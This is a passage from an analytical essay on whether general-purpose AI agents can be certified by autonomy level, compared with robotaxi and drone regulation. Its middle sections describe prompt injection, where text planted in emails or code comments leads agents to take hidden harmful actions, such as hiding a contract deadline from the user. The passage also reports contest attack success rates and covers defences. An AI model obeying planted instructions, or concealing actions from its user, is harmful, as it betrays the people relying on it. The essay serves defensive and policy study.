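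Customers who connect their own software to a model can pin it, which means using a version that the provider promises not to change. Pinning is a common answer to the problem of model updates, and it would have protected a company from a change like the GPT-4o update. It would not have helped with Anthropic's server faults, which also affected customers who had specified an exact version, and it covers only one row of the table of parts.

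A pinned version is also available only until the developer retires it. Anthropic's published policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, so the owner of a certified agent might have only two months to test a replacement and have it approved. An agent kept on an old version also misses later improvements, including fixes for known weaknesses.

Change notices address a different problem, which is that the people responsible for an agent may not know it has changed. The FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users what they changed and how the device now performs. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not proactively announced the change because it had expected it to be subtle, and promised to communicate such changes in future. But providers can only warn of effects they know about, and on 25 April OpenAI could not have warned customers about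 an effect that its tests had missed.

Automated re-testing would let a certifier check a changed system without relying on anyone's description of the change. The certifier could run the same set of tasks whenever a part changes, and at regular intervals in case a change goes unannounced. Re-testing software is inexpensive, but detecting small changes takes many tasks. If one version fails 1% of tasks and its successor fails 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

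Faults that affect few requests are much harder to find. In Anthropic's account, 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server. If we assume that those requests fail 30% of the time and others 10%, the overall failure rate rises only from 10% to 10.16%, and a tester would need about 555,000 tasks in each of the two groups compared to notice. The tester would also have to use the live service, because a separate test server might not have the fault. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

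Re-testing is not enough by itself for dangerous failures, as Bloomfield and Rushby argue of testing in general. Each new model version also resets any evidence built up through failure-free use. Pinned versions, notices and automated tests could therefore support a certificate for an agent that sorts invoices or drafts replies for a clerk to check, but they would give much weaker support to one for an agent that can make large payments without approval.

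Timing is also a problem, because an agent may have actions pending when a test fails or a limit changes. Shajari proposes numbering each state of an agent's authority. If an agent receives permission for a trade under state 41 and its limits then tighten, the state becomes 42, and the system that would carry out the trade rejects the old permission. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker, but the method uses ordinary software and does not depend on the model's internals.

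### What carmakers can still sort

Carmakers also update their systems quickly. Some send over-the-air updates every month, and Cruise corrected a fault in 950 driving systems with a single release. The more obvious difference is that UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to check each update against the approval, record the result and be able to inform the user, while no comparable duty applies to everyone who can change part of an agent. Legislators could create one for model providers and agent builders, but hardly for the owners of every website an agent might read.

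Even with such a duty, somebody would have to decide which test results still hold after a change. Carmakers can often do this because a car consists of separate systems. Regulation 156 requires them to identify which other systems depend on the one they are updating, and a new version of the music player normally doesn't change the lane-keeping software. A language model has no such divisions, so retraining it to write better code may also change how it answers a customer or when it stops to ask for approval. Nobody can tell from the list of intended changes which of the old results still hold.

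Some cars are moving toward using a single large neural network for most of the driving, so their makers cannot easily tell which behaviours retraining has left unchanged. The maker can still rerun all the driving tests, because the new version has the same job as the old one. The certifier of a general-purpose agent can also rerun the old tests, but they cover only the tasks that somebody thought to include, and users may already have moved on to others.

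## Inputs written by an attacker

Users who move on to untested tasks usually mean no harm, and a failure rate can still describe much of what they experience. An attacker searches for the inputs on which a system fails and uses them. A failure rate for a robotaxi or an invoice agent applies only if nobody is doing this.

### Accident, misuse and attack

A random hazard, such as fog on a motorway or a badly scanned invoice, occurs independently of the system. Foreseeable misuse happens when people use a system contrary to its instructions in ways the developer could have predicted from how people behave. For example, a driver may fall asleep while a Level 3 system is engaged, or a user may approve an agent's actions without reading them. In a deliberate attack, someone chooses the input to make the system fail.

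A failure rate describes random hazards well if the test had the same mix of situations as real service, because hazards such as fog don't change in response to how well a car handles them. The rate describes misuse less well because users' habits change. For example, experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than new ones. But a developer can measure habits and correct for them. For attacks, a rate means little unless it comes with a description of the attacker, including what they know and how often they can try.

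Hong and colleagues separate safety from security by the source of the risk, and give the example of a company that requires approval for refunds above $50. An agent might break this rule by mistake or because a customer tricked it. A test with honest customers could show that such mistakes are rare, but it would give almost no information about how easily a customer could trick the agent.

### Why prompt injection works

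Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls it agent hijacking. For example, an agent might search a mailbox to find out whether a supplier has charged twice. The harness adds the emails the agent finds to the model's input, so whoever wrote them has written part of that input. If one of the emails contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may carry it out.

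A language model receives a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the supplier's email all arrive in that sequence. The harness can mark where the email begins and ends, and developers can train the model to give priority to the real instructions. But the marks are also tokens, and training makes the right behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it.

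David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in December 2025 that current models "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt" (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*). He contrasts this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Programmers can stop that attack by sending their own command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data, and David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely. He recommends treating the model as "inherently confusable" and designing the rest of the system to reduce the risk and the damage.

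### Who attacked, and how often they succeeded

Early tests used fixed attacks. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, plants instructions in simulated workplaces and checks whether the agent follows them. Waghmare and Sufi analysed 949 such runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, and found that the agent achieved the attacker's goal in 47 of them (about 5%).

A fixed set of attacks goes out of date as a test of agents. In 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reported on a month-long contest in which people made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, over 60,000 of which succeeded. The organisers used the results to build a benchmark whose attacks succeeded against nearly every agent they tested. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped using the benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

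*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer contest run by the security firm Gray Swan with government institutes and AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in simulated office, coding and screen-control tasks. An attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. In most tasks, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios.

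These rates are hard to translate into everyday risk. The attackers could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause, which real attackers often don't. However, they had only one turn, so they could not adapt to an agent's replies within a conversation. The rates also average over all participants, including beginners. Gray Swan has since repeated the contest, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week bounty that pays people to attack agents in the harnesses that companies use.

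Changing the attacker can affect the success rate of attacks more than changing the model. OpenAI tested its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 in a copy of this contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) shows the same effect in coding tasks. Both attackers are versions of Shade, Gray Swan's automated tool. Each had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, but the newer one had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The figures are shares of attempts that succeeded, with the models' reasoning switched on:

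| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with a filter that inspects what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 moved from the middle of the list to the bottom, though the model itself had not changed. Anthropic considers the test far easier for attackers than real conditions, because both versions of Shade trained on the scenarios used to score them. On a separate benchmark of 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's contests, Fable 5.1 failed 0.1% of the time within one attempt and 1.0% within 15. Most competing models failed between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts.

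The figures for Fable 5.1 also depend on the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in its place when a safety filter flags a request as possible hacking. Every successful attack by the stronger Shade came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter meant to guard against hacking thus increased exposure to these attacks. A certificate would have to cover both models and the rule for switching between them.

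OpenAI's newest model, Astra, resisted 99.79% of planted instructions, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). However, OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker and measured it with tests from the same GPT-Red programme, so it may do worse against a different kind of attacker.

### A hundred tries at one per cent

If an attacker's attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1%, this is about 63% after 100 attempts and about 95% after 300. The 3/F rule comes from the same equation, so an attacker can expect to succeed within about the number of failure-free tests needed to rule out that success rate.

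Even Astra's rate of 0.21% would give an attacker about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The attempts can be spread across many copies of the agent, because one planted email can reach many of them.

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test with "very strong" attacks, which allows a comparison with the formula:

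| Attempts | Measured success | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

After 100 attempts the formula greatly overstates the risk, probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. VentureBeat reports the same pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 when it controlled a computer through the screen. The success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts, but it would have been almost 100% within 200 if the attempts were independent.

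A low average attack success rate can understate the risk, because attackers can choose their scenario. Suppose an agent has ten kinds of task, nine of which no attack can break, while attacks on the tenth succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate is 1%. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at a randomly chosen task has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, while one who knows which task is weak is almost certain to succeed.

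Attackers can also reuse successful attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of them, those that had worked against a Claude or GPT model from the contest succeeded again on the same model at least half the time. Only 0.5% of all attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but an attacker who has already found a working text can expect a much higher success rate when reusing it on that model.

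### Why ordinary tests set no bound

Suppose a company tests an email agent on 3,000 ordinary emails without a failure, which supports a claim that it fails on at most 0.1% of such emails. An attacker then finds a text that makes the agent fail half the time. The test result still holds for ordinary emails, but it gives no information about this text, which appeared in none of the 3,000. If one incoming email in 100 comes from the attacker, the overall failure rate is up to about 0.6%. The attacker controls that share and could raise it to one in ten.

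Testing each class of task separately protects a certificate when honest users change their mix of tasks, but not against attackers, because it relies on a fairly uniform failure rate within each class. The failure rate on "emails from suppliers" may be uniform enough when real suppliers write them, but an attacker posing as a supplier can always send the kind of email most likely to make the agent fail.

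A test with attackers is therefore necessary, but its result applies only to those attackers. For example, Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 reports that no attack on its browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts each, when the company's strongest safeguards were on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is optimistic about this result, but notes that OpenAI had conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic's September card explains that the attacks in its browser test were first developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. The result is good evidence that the safeguards stop those attacks, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the success rate of attacks written later against the new safeguards.

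### Road signs, satellite signals and traffic cones

Vehicles also receive inputs from attackers. Eykholt and colleagues showed in 2018 that a few stickers on a stop sign could make an image classifier label it a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. They attacked a classifier, not a complete vehicle. In 2020, researchers at the security firm McAfee altered a 35 mph sign so that the camera system in 2016 Teslas read it as 85 mph, and the cruise control began to accelerate the car.

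False satellite signals can mislead a car about its position. Regulus Cyber, a company that sells protection against such signals, reported in 2019 that it had made a Tesla Model 3 on a motorway try to exit in the wrong place. A robotaxi that compares its camera and laser readings with a detailed map is harder to fool, because the attacker has to make several sources agree.

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stopped, which is usually the safe response when something blocks a sensor, and the protesters exploited that response. Mileage records would not have predicted how often this happened, because that depended on how many people wanted to do it.

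Vehicles therefore have this problem too, and their regulators don't rely on failure rates to deal with it. UN Regulation No. 155, which took effect in January 2021, requires an authority to audit and certify the manufacturer's process for managing cybersecurity before it approves a vehicle type. The certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must assess the risks to each type, protect it against them and test the protection. An annex lists threats to consider, including forged satellite positioning messages. After sale, the manufacturer must watch for attacks, respond to them and report to the authority at least once a year. The regulation does not set a maximum success rate for attacks.

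ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021, sets out how to assess the risk of an attack. Engineers identify what an attacker might damage and trace the paths an attack could take. They rate each path's impact on safety, money, operation and privacy, and then its feasibility. One method rates feasibility by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack requires. The assessment therefore uses the difficulty of an attack where an analysis of accidental failures would use probability.

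Assessors could apply the same method to an agent. They would usually rate planted text as highly feasible, because it can require only an email account and a few hours, without any contact with the victim's systems. The David C article already links its advice to an ETSI standard on baseline cybersecurity for AI, so the assessment could build on that standard.

### What makes an attack easy to repeat

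A person can stop a robotaxi by putting a cone on it, but has to walk up to each car to do so. An altered sign affects only the cars that pass it, and witnesses or cameras may identify whoever altered it. An attacker cannot easily test 200 versions of a sign on a public road unnoticed, and a road worker can fix the sign in minutes.

Attackers who plant text face few of these limits. They can practise privately on a copy of the agent, often for the price of a subscription, and then post the finished text where thousands of agents will read it. Practice on one model also helps against others. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models they tested.

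Some attacks can affect many vehicles at once. A transmitter sending false satellite signals affects every unprotected receiver in range. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the mobile phone network, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. But the Jeep attack depended on a specific flaw in ordinary software, which a patch could fix. Training a model to resist known prompt injection attacks lowers their success rate, but the model still receives instructions and data in a single stream of text, which makes the attack possible.

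An agent's operator can make it harder for attackers to keep trying. David C notes that attackers probably have to refine their attack, so a log of failed tool calls may reveal them early. If each message has a 1% chance of success, a harness that blocks a sender after five suspicious messages would limit the attacker's overall chance to about 5%. This helps against someone who has to practise on the target itself, but much less against someone who already has a text that works.

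### Limiting the damage of a successful attack

An operator could assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage they can do. If the agent that only matches invoices reads a planted instruction, the worst result is still a wrong match on that invoice. This limit holds even if the attack works every time, so a certifier can check it without estimating how often attacks succeed. David C recommends this kind of limit on the agent's actions, enforced by ordinary code, over trying to keep malicious text away from the model.

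In *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed access rules will not be enough and that agents should learn to anticipate risks and regulate their own behaviour. This could make attacks succeed less often. But the agent would judge risks from the same text the attacker has written into, so a certifier could not rely on its judgement to set a limit.

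Restricting an agent's privileges makes it less useful. David C describes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, the agent that checks for double charges could not open the company's payment records after reading the supplier's email, because the supplier isn't allowed to see those records. If it opened the records first and then read the email, it could not write to the supplier without risking a leak of the records. The task requires reading private data and outside text and then sending a message to the supplier, so under a strict rule a human has to do part of it.

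Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a more elaborate design in 2025 that recovers some of the loss. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program from it. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts values such as an amount or a date. Ordinary code runs the program and tracks where each value came from, so planted text cannot add a step. Their system completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The attacker can still supply a false amount, and the design works best when the steps can be planned before the agent reads any outside text.

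Approval steps can stop attacks, but they interrupt users. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded attacks through their gate, which treats any outgoing message as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the recipient is on an approved list. The gate would have required approval for the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify that action. A simpler rule, which requires approval before any change, would have done so in 18. On ordinary runs, the gate added only nine approvals to those the simpler rule required, but both would have interrupted users often. The replay could not show whether the user would have noticed the attack or clicked "OK".

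Permission limits also don't prevent harm that an agent can do with the actions its job requires. Gray Swan designed its scenarios so that the harmful action would be part of the agent's task. In one, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and a planted instruction makes it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An email assistant needs permission to do both. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline. The size of the loss depends on the contract, and no permission setting limits it.

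## Which differences make certification by level infeasible

An email assistant can hide a contract deadline using only the permissions its job requires. Harms like this might suggest that nobody can certify a general-purpose agent at all. Yet robotaxis also make irreversible mistakes, fail in groups, receive new software and face attackers, and authorities let them on the road anyway. Someone who thinks agents are different needs a more careful argument, which could run as follows:

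1. A certificate by level is sound only if five conditions hold, at least roughly: a fixed system, a bounded domain, a specified function, evidence that predicts service, and limited consequences of failure.
2. A general-purpose agent fails some of these conditions.
3. Strength in the other conditions cannot make up for this.
4. Therefore nobody can soundly certify a general-purpose agent by level.

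Premise 1 concerns certificates that a buyer could rely on to predict how a system will behave. A certificate that states only how an agent and its user share the work has weaker requirements. Premise 2 is ambiguous because a system can fail a condition for very different reasons. Premise 3 is easy to overlook. Failing one condition does not by itself make certification infeasible, because something else may compensate, as an airport shuttle's track makes up for the missing driver.

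### Impossible in principle, impossible for now, or too costly

Certification is impossible in principle if the obstacle follows from what the system is, so that no better method could remove it. It is impossible with present methods if a discovery could remove the obstacle but nobody has made it yet. If the methods exist, certification is still too slow if approval would come after the product is obsolete, and too expensive if it would cost more than the product earns.

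Very little about agents makes certification by level impossible in principle. A certificate applies under stated conditions, so one for an agent "for any purpose", with no further description, would have no content. But a broad purpose could still be described. SAE describes Level 5 by what a typically skilled driver could manage, and someone might one day write a comparable description for office work.

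Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that nobody can currently know whether a safety test of any size indicates how a deep learning system will behave in future. In their view, a safety test works because a causal theory links it to later behaviour. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. Deep learning has no such equation. A trained network uses whatever correlations improve its results, and nobody can list them. The paper's example is a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the regulator's test contains the word "help" and no safe one does, the toy could pass by refusing any request with that word, and later explain bomb-making to a child who phrases the request differently.

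That conclusion goes too far, because if the regulator drew its test requests at random from those that children really make, some dangerous ones would lack the word "help", and the toy would fail the test about as often as in service. The 3/F rule works without a theory of why a system fails, provided the test has the same demand profile as service. A theory becomes necessary for situations that the test did not sample, and a general-purpose agent meets many of these. Khlaaf makes the related point that hardware components fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, but software fails systematically, because a fault stays in the design until someone changes it. A failure rate for software therefore depends on how often the conditions that trigger its faults come up, and a new mix of tasks or an attacker can change that quickly.

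Stanovsky and colleagues add that it is computationally intractable to prove even that a large language model will begin every sentence with a capital letter, whatever its input. A few lines of ordinary code in the harness can guarantee this by capitalising the first letter of each sentence. A certifier can prove very little about the model, but does not need to prove anything about it for properties that code can enforce.

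They accept that a major breakthrough could change this, so their argument is about present methods. It also applies to the neural networks in a robotaxi. Engineers have no causal theory of those either, so the lack of one cannot by itself explain why agents would be harder to certify than cars.

### Six differences against five conditions

**Open-ended tasks** leave a general-purpose agent without a bounded domain. A builder can restore one by restricting the agent to a short list of tasks, but then it is no longer general-purpose. An unrestricted agent would need a description of its domain and a way to notice when a task falls outside it, and neither exists yet. Vehicles barely have this problem, because even a Level 5 car would only drive.

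**General capability** makes it hard to specify an agent's function, and therefore to list the failures a certifier should check for. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) shows that this also affects the law, because the Act's accuracy requirement presupposes a standard for correct outputs. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and no single allocation is correct. Better tests would not help until someone with the authority decides how much each aim counts. Household robots that use a general-purpose model share this problem, but cars do not.

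**Fast and irreversible actions** make an agent's consequences harder to limit. Spending caps, delayed sending and approval steps solve much of this problem, as they do in algorithmic trading, but they work poorly for disclosures of information. The problem is arguably worse for vehicles, because a crash can't be delayed for review.

**Running many copies of an agent in parallel** weakens both the test evidence and the limit on consequences, because testing one copy reveals little about how a thousand behave together. An organisation that controls all the copies can fix both problems with group tests and shared limits, but nobody can do this on the open internet. Robotaxi fleets have these problems too, as San Francisco's blackout showed.

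**Frequent updates** mean that the certified system does not stay fixed. Pinned versions, repeated tests and audits of the update process can solve this for a narrow agent, though they add work. For a general-purpose agent, nobody can tell which old test results still hold after retraining. This difficulty comes from the agent's generality, so less frequent releases would not remove it.

**Hostile inputs** undermine the evidence for certification, because no current test can reliably set an upper limit on how often future attacks will succeed. Engineers can still limit what a successful attack can do. Vehicles face attackers too, and regulators respond by auditing how manufacturers manage the risk.

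| Difference | Condition it attacks | What engineering can restore | Do vehicles share it? | Effect on certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended tasks | Bounded domain | A short list of tasks, which ends generality | Hardly | Infeasible with present methods |
| General capability | Specified function | Restricted outputs, which also end generality | Household robots do, cars do not | Infeasible with present methods; some tasks first need a decision on what counts as correct |
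| Fast, irreversible actions | Limited consequences | Caps, delays and approvals, less so for disclosures | Yes | Costlier |
| Parallel copies | Evidence and limited consequences | Shared limits and group tests, under one owner | Yes | Costlier; infeasible for open groups |
| Frequent updates | Fixed system | Pinned versions and repeated tests | Yes, at a slower pace | Costlier |
| Hostile inputs | Evidence | Limits on the damage | Yes, but attacks are harder to repeat | Infeasible as a failure rate, feasible as a limit on damage |

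We can check that generality causes most of the difficulty by varying it separately from the other differences. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 copies of its invoice agent, replaces the model every 60 days and receives forged invoices every week. Certifying this agent takes a lot of work, but the certifier knows what to test and how much a mistake can cost. Even if a general-purpose agent ran as a single copy, never changed, performed only ten actions an hour and read only what trusted staff had written, the certifier could not say whether it would do the next day's task well.

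Hostile inputs can prevent certification even when an agent is not general. Consider an agent that only reads suppliers' emails and updates the bank accounts to which the company pays them. Its domain and function are clear, but a thief's email about a "new account" is the kind of message it is meant to process, and a single success diverts the next payment. Restricting the agent's outputs does not help, because a harmful update has the same form as a legitimate one. If an employee phones each supplier on a known number before the change takes effect, the agent works at a lower autonomy level, and a certifier could approve it at that level. As with a car that needs an attentive driver, the lower level relies on a person to make up for what the system cannot guarantee.

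Premise 3 holds only for some certificates. If a general-purpose agent runs in a sandbox with copies of the data and no network connection, it can do little direct harm, whatever the task. This limit on consequences makes up for the lack of a defined domain and function. But the sandbox doesn't ensure that the agent's work is good, and someone who acts on a wrong answer can still come to harm. The argument therefore works against certifying that an agent will do its work properly, but largely fails against certifying that it cannot take certain actions.

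### Two agents under the same test

The contrast is clearest between an agent that only matches invoices and an assistant that its owner can use for anything, with a browser, a shell and a payment card. The assistant's harness caps the card at €200 a day and requires approval for any payment above €50.

| Condition | Invoice agent | Assistant with browser, shell and card |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed system | The firm pins the model and repeats the tests before replacing it | The builder can pin the model, but websites change and the agent writes its own programs |
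| Bounded domain | Invoices, orders and delivery records; a clerk handles the rest | Whatever the owner requests |
| Specified function | Match, mismatch or refer | None that a tester could check |
| Evidence that predicts service | Old invoices, plus live ones that clerks also decide | Only for tasks that somebody thought to test |
| Limited consequences | The value of an invoice for each wrong match | €200 a day through the card; no limit on what a message or a published file can do |

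The invoice agent can meet all five conditions with ordinary engineering, although gathering enough bad invoices takes time. The assistant clearly meets only part of the last condition. The approval step adds little, since the assistant can make four €49 payments, €196 in total, without asking for approval. The owner's protection comes from the daily cap, which limits losses through the card to €6,000 in a 30-day month.

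Suppose both agents are certified "Level 4" as Feng and colleagues define it, where the user approves and the agent involves the user only to get past a blocker. The buyer of the invoice agent would learn from the certificate that clerks will see only the cases the agent refers to them. That is useful, but the description of the three answers already implies it. The buyer still needs to know how many bad invoices get through and how large an invoice the agent may match.

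The buyer of the assistant would learn that it will probably stop for a missing password or before a "consequential" action. But Feng and colleagues let the user choose beforehand which actions need approval, and they list how an agent can reliably recognise a consequential action as an open question. So the buyer could not tell whether the assistant would start a €12 monthly subscription without asking. Someone who knows Level 4 from cars might also wrongly infer that nobody needs to be ready to step in.

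A single number also hides differences between tasks. *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that one agent may have different autonomy levels for different tasks. The assistant could run commands freely while its owner makes every payment decision. A certificate that states only the highest level would be accurate about the commands but mislead the buyer about the payments. A list of limits would be more useful, such as a spending limit of €200 a day, no access to the payroll folder, and a ten-minute delay before any message is sent. A certifier can test each of these without knowing what the owner will request.

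### The case for keeping levels

Defenders of levels can accept all of this and reply that J3016 never certified safety either. Its levels establish who is driving, and legislators assigned duties on that basis. Soder and colleagues want levels for agents so that courts can judge whether developers and users took as much care as their degree of control allowed.

This purpose needs far less than a safety certificate, because a court looks back at one event in which the task, configuration and harm are already fixed. It doesn't have to predict how the agent would handle other tasks or estimate a failure rate. It needs to know who was supposed to supervise at the time, which mostly requires a record of the agent's configuration and of when the agent handed decisions to the user. Soder and colleagues recommend such logs. They also raise the possibility of requiring authorisation for Level 5 agents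 in high-risk or open-ended settings, which would use the level to trigger a safety assessment without treating it as the result of one.

Certification by level is weakest in its assumption that supervision at a given level reduces risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn revenue entirely by itself with one that can do so once its user clicks "approve". They expect the two to pose similar risks despite their different levels. They also worry that inattentive users will approve whatever appears. UN Regulation No. 157 addresses the equivalent problem in cars by requiring the system to check that the driver is available and by setting a time for the driver to respond. Until agents have something comparable, their level will show who had the duty to supervise, but not whether that person had a realistic chance to prevent the harm.

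Stanovsky and colleagues' proposal to require human approval for high-risk uses of deep learning has the same weakness. The rule amounts to a maximum autonomy level, which a harness can enforce, but it helps only if the approvers can recognise a bad action in the time they have.

### Approving an operation: the SORA method for drones

Aviation authorities faced a similar difficulty with drones, because the same drone can inspect a field or fly over a crowd. JARUS, a group of experts from national aviation authorities, developed the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for assessing the risk of a planned operation instead of approving the drone for all purposes. European authorities accept it for flights that are too risky for the basic rules but not risky enough to require full certification.

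In version 2.0 of the method, from 2019, the operator first describes the flight. The drone's size, the people below and whether the pilot can see the drone determine a ground risk class, which measures such as a parachute can lower. The likelihood of meeting crewed aircraft determines an air risk class. The two classes give a grade from I to VI, which determines how strong the evidence must be for 24 safety objectives, including crew training, maintenance and the drone's design.

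For a drone less than a metre across that flies beyond its pilot's sight, with an adequate emergency plan, the grade depends on where it flies. Over thinly populated countryside, in low airspace away from airports, its ground risk is 3 and its air risk is the second lowest of four classes, which gives grade II. Over a town, the same drone with the same autonomy has a ground risk of 5 and an air risk one class higher, which gives grade IV.

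An authority or a company's own risk officer could assess agents in this way. For the assistant with the payment card, comparing hotel prices would be a low-risk operation, and answering complaints with access to the customer database would be a high-risk one. This removes the need to certify the agent for every purpose, but each operation still needs a bounded domain, a reasonably fixed system and containment that works. SORA assessors also need not know whether a drone's photographs turn out well, because the harm from a falling drone depends on its weight, its speed and who is underneath. The harm from an agent often comes from the content of its work, so the method would suit limits on data, money and access better than the quality of an agent's decisions. It would also be expensive for a firm whose employees invent new uses every day, because the firm would need many approvals.

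### Authority that changes with the evidence

Continuous authorisation is an alternative to renewing certificates after each change. In Shajari's version, software keeps checking whether the evidence behind an agent's authority is valid and applies to the current situation. The software then determines which claims about the agent the evidence still supports, and a policy turns those claims into permissions, up to a ceiling set by the agent's owner. After a market crash, for example, a trading agent might drop from live trading to smaller positions, then to trades that a human approves, or to only making recommendations. It can regain its authority when new evidence supports that.

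Shajari's mathematics also shows why a single scale of autonomy levels is too simple. One set of permissions may allow large trades in one market, while another allows small trades in ten. Neither set contains the other, so neither is higher, but autonomy levels impose an order on them anyway.

This approach allows the system to change, but something has to detect each change, and server faults like Anthropic's in 2025 went unrecognised for weeks. It also needs a checkpoint that the agent cannot bypass and a description of the conditions under which each test result applies, which brings back the need for a bounded domain. Shajari acknowledges that writing a requirement into the system protects nobody if nobody can observe whether the agent meets it, and that many social and ethical requirements have this problem. The only trials so far used a simulated broker, so the approach is still only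 a design for general-purpose agents.

### Safety cases and profiles

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Britain made safety cases a legal requirement for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. According to Feng and colleagues, a safety case states the objectives a system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments and the scope within which they hold.

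The form lets developers choose their argument, so one who lacks one of the five conditions can rely more on another. For the sandboxed agent, the case would rest almost entirely on limited consequences, and an assessor would know to attack the sandbox. Khlaaf distinguishes system requirements from safety requirements. In her example, a system requirement is that a self-driving car must choose the correct lane for its turn. The matching safety requirement forbids crossing a lane boundary if that would make other road users brake, accelerate or corner too sharply, and it applies wherever the car is going. An agent could have a similar safety requirement, such as that no customer data leaves the company without a named person's approval. This can be stated and tested without specifying the agent's tasks.

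A safety case still needs evidence, though. An argument that the assistant gives sound financial advice would still need a defined function and representative tests. The flexible format also puts a heavy burden on the assessor, because a persuasive safety case can leave out an important failure.

INSYTE, a classification framework for systems from traditional AI to agents, grades a system on several dimensions instead of one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile does the same with autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Of the alternatives, these schemes require the least, mainly that a system's configuration stay the same long enough to describe. A buyer could see from them why the invoice agent and the assistant are different even if both have the same autonomy grade. But a profile only describes a system, and four scales of six grades allow 1,296 combinations, so a regulator would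 have to group them before attaching any rules. It could reasonably require a safety case for agents with high generality and high efficacy, and accept a simple declaration for the others.

### What laws passed in 2026 require

Legislators have so far chosen to audit developers instead. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to regulate the safety of the largest AI developers, and the first to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026).

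The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits based on developer size, covering companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it complies with the Act's framework and disclosure rules. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report.

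Like the approval of a carmaker's update process, the audit examines an organisation and can continue while models change. It does not need any of the five conditions to hold for a particular agent. But it offers the buyer of the assistant very little, because the developer sets its own risk thresholds and the law concentrates on disasters. The law defines these as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. An agent that emptied one firm's account would not meet that definition.

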